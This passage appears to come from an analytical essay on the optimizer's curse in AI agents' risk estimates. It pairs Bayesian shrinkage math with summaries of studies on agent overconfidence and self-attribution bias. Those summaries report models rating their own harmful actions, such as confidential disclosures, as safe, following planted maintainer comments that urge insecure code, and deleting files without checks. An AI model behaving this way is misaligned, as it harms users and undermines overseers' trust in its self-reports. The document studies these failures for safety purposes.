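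Twenty AI agents are also unlikely to make twenty independent judgements, especially if they run on the same model, and even different models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random, and more accurate models agreed more. The paper also simulated twenty firms, each using a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. About 20% of the applicants were rejected by every firm, against 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently at random. Some of that agreement is legitimate, because some applicants really are a poor fit, but the simulation shows that the chance of at least one "yes"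 can be much lower than the formula for independent judges predicts.

The same correlation makes it harder for the agents to correct one another by voting, which is one of the remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If most of the twenty agents misunderstand what the cache is for, a vote will approve clearing it.

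### What the final estimate leaves out

Suppose the engineer's colleague reviews the agent's plan before it runs and sees only "clear the shared cache, estimated risk 0.6%." The colleague wants to correct the figure for the optimizer's curse. If the agent takes the first shortcut that passes, the figure is 0.6% on average whether that shortcut was the first it thought of or the twentieth, so the colleague can't tell from the figure how many shortcuts the agent considered.

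The reviewer would also need to know how noisy the estimate is and what such shortcuts are usually like. Rasmusen gives a formula for how much better a new policy must look than a known one before a firm should adopt it. Written for risks in powers of ten, it is

stricter limit = known risk − (noise² / spread²) × (class average − known risk)

The noise is the standard deviation of the estimation error, and the spread is the standard deviation of the true risks within the class. If shortcuts have an average risk of 5% and a spread of half a power of ten, the agent should take one in place of the 1% procedure only if its estimate is below 0.2%. With a spread of a quarter of a power of ten, the limit drops to about 0.0016%. In the worked example, every shortcut has a true risk of exactly 5%, so no estimate would be low enough. But if the 0.6% came from a long record of clearing this cache, the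 estimate would have almost no noise and need no correction. The same line could appear in the plan in any of these cases.

Repeated estimates of one action make the figure even harder to interpret. Suppose the reviewer knows that the true risk of clearing the cache is either 0.5% or 5%, and that the noise is half a power of ten. If the agent made a single estimate, a result of 0.6% is 5.4 times as likely when the true risk is 0.5% as when it is 5%. But if the agent was willing to make up to ten independent estimates and stop at the first one below 1%, a reported 0.6% is only 1.05 times as likely. Each estimate is less likely to fall below 1% when the true risk is 5%, but the agent then tends to make more of them. The reported 0.6% is therefore almost worthless as evidence, although the plan looks the same to the reviewer. Refusals by other agents that considered the same action cause the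 same problem, because the reviewer sees only the approval.

An agent that considers more shortcuts will propose a dangerous one more often. If it considers one shortcut per task, it will propose one with a 5% risk in about 8% of its tasks, but if it is willing to consider twenty, it will do so in 82%. A reviewer who already knows the noise in the agent's estimates and the usual range of risks learns nothing more about the proposed shortcut from the rejected ones, provided their errors are independent.

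## Can an agent correct for the curse by reasoning as a Bayesian?

The colleague reviewing the agent's plan couldn't correct the 0.6% without knowing how noisy the agent's estimates are and how risky such shortcuts usually are. An agent that knows both can correct the estimate itself before it chooses. Smith and Winkler propose this remedy in a passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The decision-maker starts with a *prior*, the probability distribution it assigns to the true values before seeing any estimates. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the estimates to give a *posterior*, the distribution of the true values given those estimates. The decision-maker then ranks the options by their posterior means instead of by the raw estimates.

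The effect is *shrinkage*, which moves a noisy estimate towards the average for its class, by more when the noise is larger.

### The shrinkage formula

Let's measure risks in powers of ten again, so that 1% is −2 and 0.1% is −3. Suppose the true risks in a class of actions follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. The agent's estimate *x* is the true risk *t* plus a normal error with standard deviation *e*. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so the posterior density of *t* is proportional to

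exp( −(*t* − μ)² / 2*s*² − (*x* − *t*)² / 2*e*² )

The exponent is quadratic in *t*, so the posterior is also a normal distribution. It peaks where (*t* − μ)/*s*² = (*x* − *t*)/*e*², and solving for *t* gives

posterior mean = μ + *w*(*x* − μ), where *w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

The posterior variance is *s*²*e*² / (*s*² + *e*²). If the agent's estimates are exact, *w* is 1 and the estimate needs no correction. If they are pure noise, *w* is close to 0 and the agent should use the class average instead.

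Suppose the risks of the shortcuts open to the agent have a median of 5% and a standard deviation of half a power of ten, and the agent estimates the risk of one shortcut at 0.2%. If the agent's errors also have a standard deviation of half a power of ten, *w* is 1/2. The posterior is then centred on 1%, which is halfway between 5% and 0.2% on the log scale and five times the agent's estimate. The true risk is as likely to be above 1% as below it.

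The mean of the posterior in plain percentages is about 1.4%, which is higher than the median because the distribution stretches further upwards than downwards. The mean determines how many losses to expect, so a thousand such shortcuts would cause about fourteen losses, rather than the two implied by the raw estimates. If the agent's errors have a standard deviation of one power of ten, *w* falls to 1/5, the median rises to about 2.6% and the mean to about 4.5%.

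Under Rasmusen's rule, the agent should prefer a shortcut to the 1% procedure if it estimates the shortcut's risk at less than 0.2%. When the estimate is 0.2%, the shortcut's median risk equals the procedure's risk, but its expected losses are still higher. The expected losses would be equal if the estimate were about 0.1%.

### Why the number of options drops out

The optimizer's curse grows with the number of shortcuts the agent considers. The formula doesn't include that number, but it still corrects for this growth, because the lowest of many estimates lies further below the class average and shrinkage raises it by a fixed proportion of that distance. With ten shortcuts and the same spread and noise of half a power of ten each, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 × √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.09 powers of ten below the class average. Shrinkage raises it by half of that, a factor of 3.5, which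 equals the understatement that Hu and Tang's formula gives for ten such actions.

The general proof, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) sets out for values, doesn't require normal distributions. Let *V* stand for all the estimates and *c* for the action with the lowest posterior mean. Once we know *V*, we know which action is *c*, and the average true risk of *c* given *V* is by definition its posterior mean. So

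E[truth(*c*) − posterior mean(*c*)] = E[ E[truth(*c*) | *V*] − posterior mean(*c*) ] = 0

The post also shows that no other rule using the same estimates can pick actions with a lower average risk than this way of choosing does.

This also explains why the curse doesn't violate the law of iterated expectations. By that law, the average of a person's updated expectations equals the expectation they started with, so they shouldn't be able to predict their own disappointment. The apparent conflict confused a reader of Gelman's 2026 post for a long while. An estimate is unbiased if, with the true risk held fixed, repeated estimates average out to the truth. The law instead concerns the average over the true risks that could have produced a given estimate. The agent needs this second average because, when it chooses, it knows the estimates but not the true risks.

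Statisticians have disagreed about whether a Bayesian ever has to adjust for selection. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) traces the view that no adjustment is needed back to Dawid, who argued in 1994 that a posterior already takes the observed data into account. Later work, including a 2012 paper by Yekutieli, found that this holds only under certain conditions. Mudd and colleagues prove that no adjustment is needed when each option has its own true value and the selection depends only on the estimates. Selection then multiplies the probability of every possible true value by the same factor, which cancels.

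Someone who tests a single change repeatedly and uses only the tests it passed needs to adjust for that selection. An agent does the same if it estimates the risk of clearing the cache up to ten times and reports only the first answer below 1%. If that answer is 0.2% and the errors are independent, the correct posterior median is about 1.6%, compared with 1% if the agent had made a single estimate of 0.2%. An agent that updated on all its answers would need no special correction.

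### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all the actions belong to one class and all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change their order. The agent picks the same action as before, but has a more accurate figure to compare with its risk limit. If some estimates are noisier than others, the order can change. These four shortcuts all come from the class with a median risk of 5%:

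| Raw estimate | Standard deviation of the error, in powers of ten | Posterior median | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.02% | 1 | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The shortcut with the highest raw estimate has the lowest expected risk. The shortcut whose 0.02% estimate was a wild guess is more than twice as dangerous on average, even though its raw estimate is fifty times lower.

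A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50, and nine others have labels that could be wrong by up to 19 coins either way. The highest label among the nine is 60, but each of the nine boxes contains 45 coins, so someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets five fewer coins than the box marked 50 contains.

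The agent may not know which of its estimates are noisy. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found that if reliability varies enough between options, the option that looks best can predictably be the wrong one. Suppose an estimate from our agent is equally likely to be careful, with an error of 0.1 powers of ten, or a wild guess, with an error of 1. An estimate of 1% then implies an expected risk of 3.6%, while an estimate of 0.2% implies 4.0%. The lower estimate implies the higher risk because it has a 90% chance of being a wild guess, compared with 49% for the 1% estimate.

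### Learning the prior from the estimates

In lecture notes, Ben-Haim describes the Bayesian solution and then asks where the probability distributions would come from. One answer is a hierarchical model, which also treats the class average and spread as unknown and estimates them from the data. In the version that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* attributes to Smith and Winkler, each estimate moves towards a weighted average of the prior mean and the mean of all the estimates.

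Gelman discusses this approach in his July 2026 post, along with a second method, the parametric bootstrap. Gelman, Rogard and Lu had compared the two in a 2007 paper on decision trees, written independently of Smith and Winkler. The parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a fitted model, repeats the whole process of estimating and choosing, and measures how far the chosen options fall short of their estimates. An agent could use it to find out how far its own procedure understates risk, but the simulation would need a realistic level of noise.

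The agent can't get that noise level from a single list of estimates. Suppose its estimates for a large number of shortcuts have a standard deviation of 0.71 powers of ten. The true risks could have a spread of 0.5 with noise of 0.5, a spread of 0.7 with noise of 0.1, or a spread of 0.1 with noise of 0.7. With a class median of 5%, an estimate of 0.2% would shrink to 1% in the first case, 0.21% in the second and 4.7% in the third. Repeating the estimates would show how much the agent's answers vary, but to measure an error they all share, the agent needs to know what actually happened after similar actions.

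Companies that run many experiments have much better data. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, can estimate how noisy each result is from the size of the experiment, and the typical size of a product change's effect from past experiments. In an earlier paper with the same title, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) checked their corrections against 167 experiments that had replication studies. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error by 12%, and their "hybrid" version by 21%.

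The hybrid version treats results far from the average as probably real outliers, so it hardly shrinks them. This makes it less sensitive to a mistaken prior, and in simulations it beat the unadjusted estimates even when the prior mean was wrong. It would be a risky rule for an agent that guesses. If extreme estimates usually come from wild guesses, as in the example of the agent that can't tell which of its estimates are careful, they need more shrinkage. With a class median of 5%, and spread and noise of half a power of ten each, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 0.02% into 0.32%, but the hybrid rule turns it into only 0.04%.

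### Can a capable agent remove the bias?

Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in 2011. On the optimistic view, a sufficiently capable agent would apply it routinely. It could know about the optimizer's curse, keep records of how similar actions turned out, and treat its estimates for unfamiliar actions as noisier. It could also reason by analogy. Even if it had never seen a particular directory, it would know that programs often read from directories on shared machines, and could check for one before deleting anything.

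A commenter on Muehlhauser's post objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, which would presumably suffer from the same curse. The proof answers this objection if the prior and the noise level are right. If they are wrong, the adjusted estimates still contain errors, and the agent may choose an action because of those errors. Even a modest-looking prior can cause this problem. An agent that knows little about shortcuts might assume that their risks have a spread of two powers of ten when the real spread is half a power of ten. Its estimate of 0.2% would then rise only to 0.24%, because a wide prior leaves almost all the weight on the original estimate. *AISC team report*, which describes a research group's discussions of the subject, says that maximising expected value is always optimal for an agent with well-calibrated beliefs, but that the results can be very sensitive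 to the choice of prior.

Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, accepts that removing the curse is possible in theory but argues that it requires a certainty about probability distributions that nobody can have in practice. That is true of removing it completely, but an agent can reduce it with much less certainty. In the first worked example, the correct posterior median was 1%. If the agent had thought the class median was 2% instead of 5%, it would have arrived at 0.63%, much closer than the raw 0.2%. Any class median above 0.2% would have improved on the raw estimate. But a partial correction may not be enough to change the decision. With a class median of 2%, the expected risk is about 0.9%, so an agent with a 1% limit would act even though the correct figure, 1.4%, is over the limit.

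The other pessimistic argument starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a worse guide to their productivity. Yudkowsky calls the combination of this law with the optimizer's curse *Goodhart's curse*. An agent that searches widely for options that score well on some measure will tend to find the ones where the measure is most wrong. According to the wiki entry *Goodhart's Curse*, the Bayesian remedy is also vulnerable because it assumes that the prior and the noise estimates are perfect, and a wide enough search is likely to find options for which they are wrong.

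Goodhart's curse also covers mistakes about what to measure, which better estimates can't fix. Suppose a developer defines harm as data loss that somebody reports within a week. An agent could estimate the risk of that perfectly and conclude that deleting records used only in the annual audit carries almost no risk. Shrinkage wouldn't help, because the error is in the definition of harm and not in the estimate.

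It is less clear how much damage Goodhart's curse does. Even according to the wiki entry, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for it. If the measure and the real goal follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the highest score is still the best strategy, and the result is probably very good, though not as good as the score suggests. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out that the curse also applies to buying apples at a grocery store, so even if it applies to an AI system, the bias may not be large enough to cause a catastrophe.

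### A prior from the same faulty model

An agent without records may also have to guess the class average, and that guess can share a mistake with its estimate for a particular action. Suppose the agent underestimates the risk of every shortcut by a factor of five, so it puts the class median at 1% when it is really 5%. With equal spread and noise, it shrinks an estimate of 0.2% to 0.45%. Someone who knew about the mistake would raise the estimate to 1%, combine it with the true class median of 5%, and get 2.2%. The agent's answer is still too low by a factor of five because shrinkage removes the error that selection created but doesn't correct the existing bias.

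To see how often researchers rely on one model in this way, Bastani and colleagues searched recent papers in *Management Science* and found 55 that used data to choose a policy and then estimated its benefit. All but two estimated the benefit with the same kind of model that was used to choose the policy, and 35 used exactly the same model. Among the papers that justified this choice, the most common reason was the model's accuracy, which doesn't help if the model is wrong about unusual decisions.

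Shrinkage can even introduce such errors. Bastani and colleagues give the example of ridge regression, which pulls a model's coefficients towards zero to keep it from fitting noise. The resulting bias is small on data like the training data but can become arbitrarily large when a new policy leads to different situations. The same could happen to an agent that learned its prior from routine clean-ups and applied it to an action nobody had tried before.

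### Choosing a convenient class

An action belongs to many classes. Clearing the shared cache is a cache deletion, an unsanctioned shortcut and a change to a system that other teams use. Suppose the median risks for these classes are 0.5%, 5% and 20%, each with a spread of half a power of ten. If the noise in the agent's estimate is also half a power of ten, the Bayesian correction raises an estimate of 0.2% to 0.32%, 1% or 2%, depending on the class.

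If the agent tries all three reference classes and uses the lowest risk estimate, it is selecting among priors just as it selected among actions. The reported estimate would be too favourable even if each calculation were correct for its class. The agent could avoid choosing by combining everything it knows about the action, but it would then need to know how risky cache deletions are when they are also unsanctioned and affect other teams, and there may be very few records of those. If the developer fixes the class in advance, the agent can't pick the one with the lowest estimate, though the developer's choice may also be wrong.

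### A hazard outside the prior

*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) retracts its author's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves predictable disappointment. The proof of that claim assumes that the prior is objectively correct. A common weaker assumption, called realizability, is that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true, but the world is more complicated than any set of hypotheses an agent can hold. The post therefore treats calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events happen, as a separate requirement. An agent that learns from its mistakes can't keep accepting risk estimates that have repeatedly turned out too low. However, this doesn't help with extreme cases it has rarely met, and rare harms give it few mistakes to learn from.

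The directory that the billing system reads from is a harder case. The agent correctly estimated the risk of nine other actions at 1%, but it put the risk of emptying this directory at 0.1% when the true risk was 20%. Suppose the agent knows the other nine so well that their estimates stay at 1%, and it shrinks the directory estimate toward a class median of 1%, with spread and noise of half a power of ten each. The expected risk of emptying the directory rises only to 0.44%, so the agent still picks it.

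If the agent recognised how little it knew about the directory and set the noise at a full power of ten, the expected risk would be 1.07%, and it would narrowly prefer one of the other nine actions, at 1%. This supports the optimists, since an agent that is properly unsure of its estimate can avoid a hazard it hasn't identified. But it would still put the probability that the risk is 20% or more at only about 1 in 2,500, and it would have chosen the riskier action if its estimate had been slightly lower.

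The agent could also allow for hidden hazards directly. If it assumed a 5% chance that some unknown program depends on the directory, and a 20% risk of harm in that case, the expected risk would be about 1.4% even with the original noise level. To justify the 5%, it would need to know how often directories that look unused turn out to be in use.

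## How well do current agents judge the risk of their own actions?

To allow for hidden hazards, an agent needs to know how often its judgement misses them. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents judge their own work, but in most experiments the agent rates one action or one finished task at a time. Because the agent isn't choosing between options, any error in its rating either existed already or arose because it had committed to the action. The optimizer's curse adds further error when an agent uses its risk estimates to choose between actions.

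### The same action, rated twice

A model has a *self-attribution bias* if it rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking ten language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to rate actions in three versions of a conversation. In the baseline version, the model saw the action in a fresh conversation, as something a user had submitted for review. In the "same-turn" version, it produced the action and rated it in a single reply. In the "previous-turn" version, the action appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

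Khullar and colleagues had models write patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults with tests that show whether a patch fixes them, and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. They measured the ratings' *discrimination*, or how well they separated good patches from bad ones, using AUROC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 for ratings made in a fresh conversation, 0.89 for ratings made in the same turn as the patch, and 0.92 when the model had written the patch in a previous turn. The bias mainly raised the ratings of patches that failed their tests, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. It isn't clear which model these figures describe, because the paper attributes the self-ratings to GPT-5 in a caption but names Claude Sonnet 4 in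 the main text.

In a second experiment, on security, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that were made to look like notes from its maintainers and encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database queries insecurely. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed the comments, and asked whether each patch should be approved. In one setting, approval was five times as likely when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own.

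The largest swings in risk ratings came from a simulated company where an AI assistant could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a disclosure at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when it appeared as the model's own action. Swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

Simply telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its risk ratings. The average typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently help. The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action it was rating. When the patches came from elsewhere, AUROC was 0.99 in both formats that attributed them to the model, so a developer who tests a self-check on ready-made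 examples could miss the bias.

The bias also appeared in some computer-use scenarios that the models hadn't produced themselves. But when the models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, only three of the ten were more lenient if an essay was presented as their own, and Gemma 3 27B was 2.4 points harsher.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple conversations, and they don't know how strong the effect would be in a long task or when a model does something seriously harmful of its own accord. They also excluded from the comparison some cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action. The ratings were scores out of ten, not probabilities, so they can't be converted into powers of ten and added to the selection errors calculated earlier.

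One of the smaller experiments helps separate commitment from selection. The models rated every answer to a multiple-choice question, picked one, and then rated them all again. In the second round, they tended to favour the answer they had picked, though less consistently than in the coding experiments. Selection alone would have the opposite effect. An answer that wins on a noisy first rating was probably rated too high, so an independent second rating should be lower on average. An agent that picks the command with the lowest estimated risk and then asks itself, in the same conversation, whether the command is safe could therefore underestimate the risk through both selection and commitment, and the check wouldn't reveal the selection error.

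### Predicted success and actual success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of completing a programming task. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. For each task, one agent wrote a patch and a second agent running on the same model estimated the patch's probability of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it. Each model produced only one patch per task, so nobody selected among rival patches.

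| Model | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted after reviewing the patch | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

After an ordinary review, the agents understated the probability of failure by factors of 2.4, 3.4 and 1.9. Their estimates also barely separated good patches from bad ones, with AUROCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, far below the 0.99 that Khullar and colleagues found, even though these agents also judged the patches outside the conversation that produced them. The tasks were different, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a fresh conversation doesn't guarantee a reliable rating.

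Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for tasks that failed put the chance of success at 70% or higher. Only 11% of the estimates for tasks that succeeded put it below 30%. A rule that let an agent proceed whenever it predicted at least a 70% chance of success would therefore have let through most of the failures.

Seeing the finished patch may have made the estimates worse. One task was to add a display setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main difficulty, finding the exact name of an internal option. After reading a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

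Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by 13 to 15 percentage points, at about twice the cost per task. It improved discrimination for Gemini and Claude, whose estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones, though again the differences could be chance. Discrimination did not improve for GPT, whose estimates fell equally for both. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

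Before starting work, all three models forecast the same result, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. Such shared errors limit the value of a second opinion from another model.

Success is also different from safety. A patch that fails its tests may do no harm if nobody uses it, while an agent that clears a shared cache can succeed in finishing the build but destroy another team's data. An agent that overestimates its chance of success may also underestimate the harm it could do, but these experiments don't show that it does. The failure rates in the table are between 65% and 78%, which leaves little room to overestimate them. By contrast, if the risk is 1%, a cautious agent that estimates 10% overestimates it by a factor of ten.

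### Newer models and longer tasks

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model than those in these two studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in August 2026. The model looked up articles to answer 300 questions and, at each step, estimated the chance that its final answer would be right. It was right 72% of the time, but its estimates were too high at every step, by an average of 25 percentage points early in a run and 61 points late. The late figure comes from only 13 estimates.

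Lin and colleagues also gave two small open-weight models simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B underestimated its chance of success by 12 percentage points during the first ten steps and overestimated it by 42 during the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B overestimated its chance by 30 points during the first ten steps and by 83 during the last ten. Successful runs tend to finish early, so the late estimates come mostly from failing runs, and the agents didn't lower their estimates nearly enough as failure became likely. Llama's estimates had an AUROC of 0.29, so it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed than in those that succeeded.

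Both models were also underconfident about individual steps, even late in a run when they were overconfident about the whole task. So an agent's errors on one kind of question don't reliably predict its errors on another. Lin and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about agents from their results.

Agents can also become too pessimistic about a task. Kaddour and colleagues had an agent review unfinished work after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the steps. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average forecast of success fell from 58% to 17%, below the true success rate of 27%. The falling estimates were little help in spotting failures, because they fell further in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points).

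The tools an agent uses to gather evidence may also affect its confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared a small Qwen model's confidence in its wrong answers with and without tools. On one set of factual questions, training the model to use web search raised this confidence from 88% to 95%. On competition maths problems, training it to run code lowered the figure from 97% to 87%, which is still very high. An agent unsure about a directory might therefore do better to check which programs have it open than to read documentation about it.

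### Knowing the danger and acting anyway

An agent may know that an action is dangerous and still take it without considering the risk. Tang, Li and colleagues studied this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), mostly with models from 2024, so their percentages don't describe current agents. They ran agents on tasks with simulated tools, used a language model to pick out runs with risky actions, and kept 328 of them. In one, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help freeing up space, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they were important.

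Tang and colleagues tested nine models in three ways on each run. When they described the action in general terms and asked whether it was risky, every model said yes more than 98% of the time. When they showed the models the full record of the run and asked the same question, the models said yes 78% of the time on average. When they placed the models in the situation just before the risky action and told them to carry on, the models acted safely only 13% of the time.

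In the last test, nobody asked the agent about risk, so it may have made no risk estimate that selection could distort. A prompt with safety guidelines raised the share of safe responses from 14% to 45% across the eight models that Tang and colleagues tested this way. The share rose to 69% when they also added a step that summarised the situation in general terms and a verifier, using the same model as the agent, that then reviewed each proposed action. The models evidently had much of the knowledge they needed but often didn't apply it while working on the task.

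Tang and colleagues chose the situations because agents had already acted unsafely in them, and a response passed only if it got the highest safety score. The low figure of 13% therefore doesn't mean that agents act dangerously in most ordinary tasks. Every action in the first two tests was risky, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. These tests can't show whether a model would also raise false alarms about safe actions.

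In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. They gave 20 models 1,249 partly completed tasks and had AI judges assess separately whether a model recognised the risk in its written reasoning and whether its next action was safe. Models that recognised a risk tended to act more safely, but they didn't always act safely.

Agents acted unsafely much more often when the request itself required a risky action. When there was a safe way to do what the user asked, the leading commercial models acted unsafely in 5 to 7% of cases. Otherwise, they did so in 27 to 40%, although they could have asked for confirmation, suggested an alternative or refused. For general open-weight models, the ranges were 12 to 22% and 58 to 83%.

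Some scenarios removed a check before the action took effect, such as a confirmation prompt. A command that is acceptable when someone will confirm it may be dangerous when it takes effect at once. Across the models, 52% of the responses that had been safe in the original scenario became unsafe when the check was removed. Some of these might have changed anyway if the model had answered the original scenario again, and the figure leaves out responses that changed from unsafe to safe. Still, the models often weren't careful enough without the check, and an agent acting on its own risk estimate has no such check.

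### Telling one option from another

An agent's confidence can separate easy tasks from hard ones without helping it choose between actions in the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes a small Qwen agent trained to predict whether it would eventually succeed. On recorded runs in three simulated environments, its AUROC rose from roughly chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of this improvement may only reflect how far the run had got, since a predictor that used just the step number and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86. In live runs, the trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more difficulty telling successful attempts from unsuccessful ones at the same task.

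*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one question, whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If an AI judge gives all four the same top score, the choice between them is random and the chosen answer's average quality is 0.74. The judge's scores could still agree well with true quality across many questions, because most of that agreement may come from telling good sets of answers from bad ones.

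The same distinction determines how much an agent should trust a difference between two of its risk estimates. Suppose that for two actions in the same task, the agent gives the safer one the lower estimate in a fraction *c* of cases. If the true risks and the errors follow normal distributions, the shrinkage weight is

*w* = sin²(π(*c* − 1/2))

When the true risks vary as much as the noise in the estimates, as in the earlier examples, *c* is 75% and *w* is 0.5. If *c* is only 60%, *w* falls to about 0.1, so nine tenths of the estimated difference from the class average is noise. If the true risks of ten actions vary by half a power of ten, an agent that orders 75% of pairs correctly understates the risk of the action it picks by a factor of 3.5, and one that orders 60% correctly understates it by a factor of about 180. These figures assume that the estimates scatter around the true risks.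 An agent that gave every action nearly the same estimate could also order them badly but make smaller errors.

More options also make the choice itself harder. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), AI judges were less accurate at picking out a sound piece of research when it appeared with four to seven flawed versions than when it appeared with one. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because each extra flawed version could get the highest score. The experiment did not measure how much the judges overrated the versions they chose.

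Kaddour and colleagues measured, on a small scale, the effect of selecting between estimates. They combined an agent's forecasts of success from before and after the work, either by averaging the two or by taking the higher one. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average exceeded the true success rate by 37 percentage points and the higher forecast by 44. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 36 and 46 points. Taking the higher forecast instead of the average therefore added 7 to 10 points to an already large overconfidence. Yet for both models the higher forecast separated successes from failures better than the average did, so an estimate can be useful for ranking tasks and still be badly wrong about the chance of success. However, this selection was between two forecasts for the same patch, not between different actions.

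### An experiment that would isolate selection

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of candidate actions and measured how much an agent understates the risk of the one it chooses. Hu and Tang came closest with their self-rewritten instructions, but they varied the number of test items and kept the number of new versions at four. In one analysis, they chose the best version using some of the items and scored it again on others. With 16 items, only 1 to 51% of the winner's lead over the average version in its round remained on the second set. This shows that selection inflated the winner's lead, but the lead was in measured accuracy, not self-rated risk.

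*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compares a brute-force search through thousands of candidate designs for training image classifiers with language models that proposed between 10 and 270. On one benchmark, where a quick test of a design was almost unrelated to its final performance, the brute-force search had the highest average quick-test score and the lowest average final result. But the language models also proposed different kinds of designs, so the number of candidates may not explain the difference. The paper describes a control that would help separate these explanations by fully evaluating a smaller random sample of the brute-force candidates, without using the quick test to select any.

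A similar control would work for agents. Experimenters could create many disposable copies of a machine with a full disk and write thirty candidate actions for freeing space. The copies would look identical to the agent but differ in which files other programs needed. The experimenters would choose the share of copies in which each action destroys needed data, so they would know its true risk exactly, even if it was only 1%. They would repeat this for about a hundred tasks.

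The agent would first estimate the probability of harm for each of the thirty actions in a fresh conversation, before any action is chosen. The average error of these estimates is the bias that exists before selection. The experimenters would then draw random lists of one, three and ten actions from the thirty and take the action with the lowest estimate from each list. Random lists have the same average risk and the same existing bias whatever their length, so if the error in the selected actions' estimates grows with list length, selection is the cause.

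Suppose all the actions are equally risky, and the agent's estimates halve every risk and also contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. The agent would understate the chosen action's risk by a factor of 2 with one action, 5.3 with three and 12 with ten, whereas the factor would be 2 for every list if selection had no effect. With a hundred tasks and one list of each length per task, the difference between one action and three would be about seven times its standard error. If three quarters of the error variance were common to all the actions in a task, the difference would be half as large in powers of ten. Its standard error would also halve, because the common error affects both lists equally and cancels out, so the difference would still be about seven times its standard error.

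The experimenters could also obtain a *fresh estimate*, a new estimate of the chosen action's risk that played no part in choosing it. If the first estimate was low by chance, the fresh one should usually be higher. If the agent misunderstands the action the same way every time, the error would affect both estimates, and only a comparison with the known true risk would reveal it.

To measure commitment separately, the experimenters would let the agent choose the action in half the cases and assign it one at random in the other half. They would match the two groups on the agent's first estimates and the true risks, then ask for another estimate in the same conversation. If the agent's estimates fell further for the actions it had chosen than for those assigned to it, the difference would be the effect of having chosen.

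In a last set of runs, the experimenters would tell the agent to free up space without asking it for risk estimates. They could then compare its actions with the estimates it had given in other runs. If it often took actions it had rated more dangerous than the alternatives, it wasn't using those estimates to choose, and correcting them for selection wouldn't prevent the losses.

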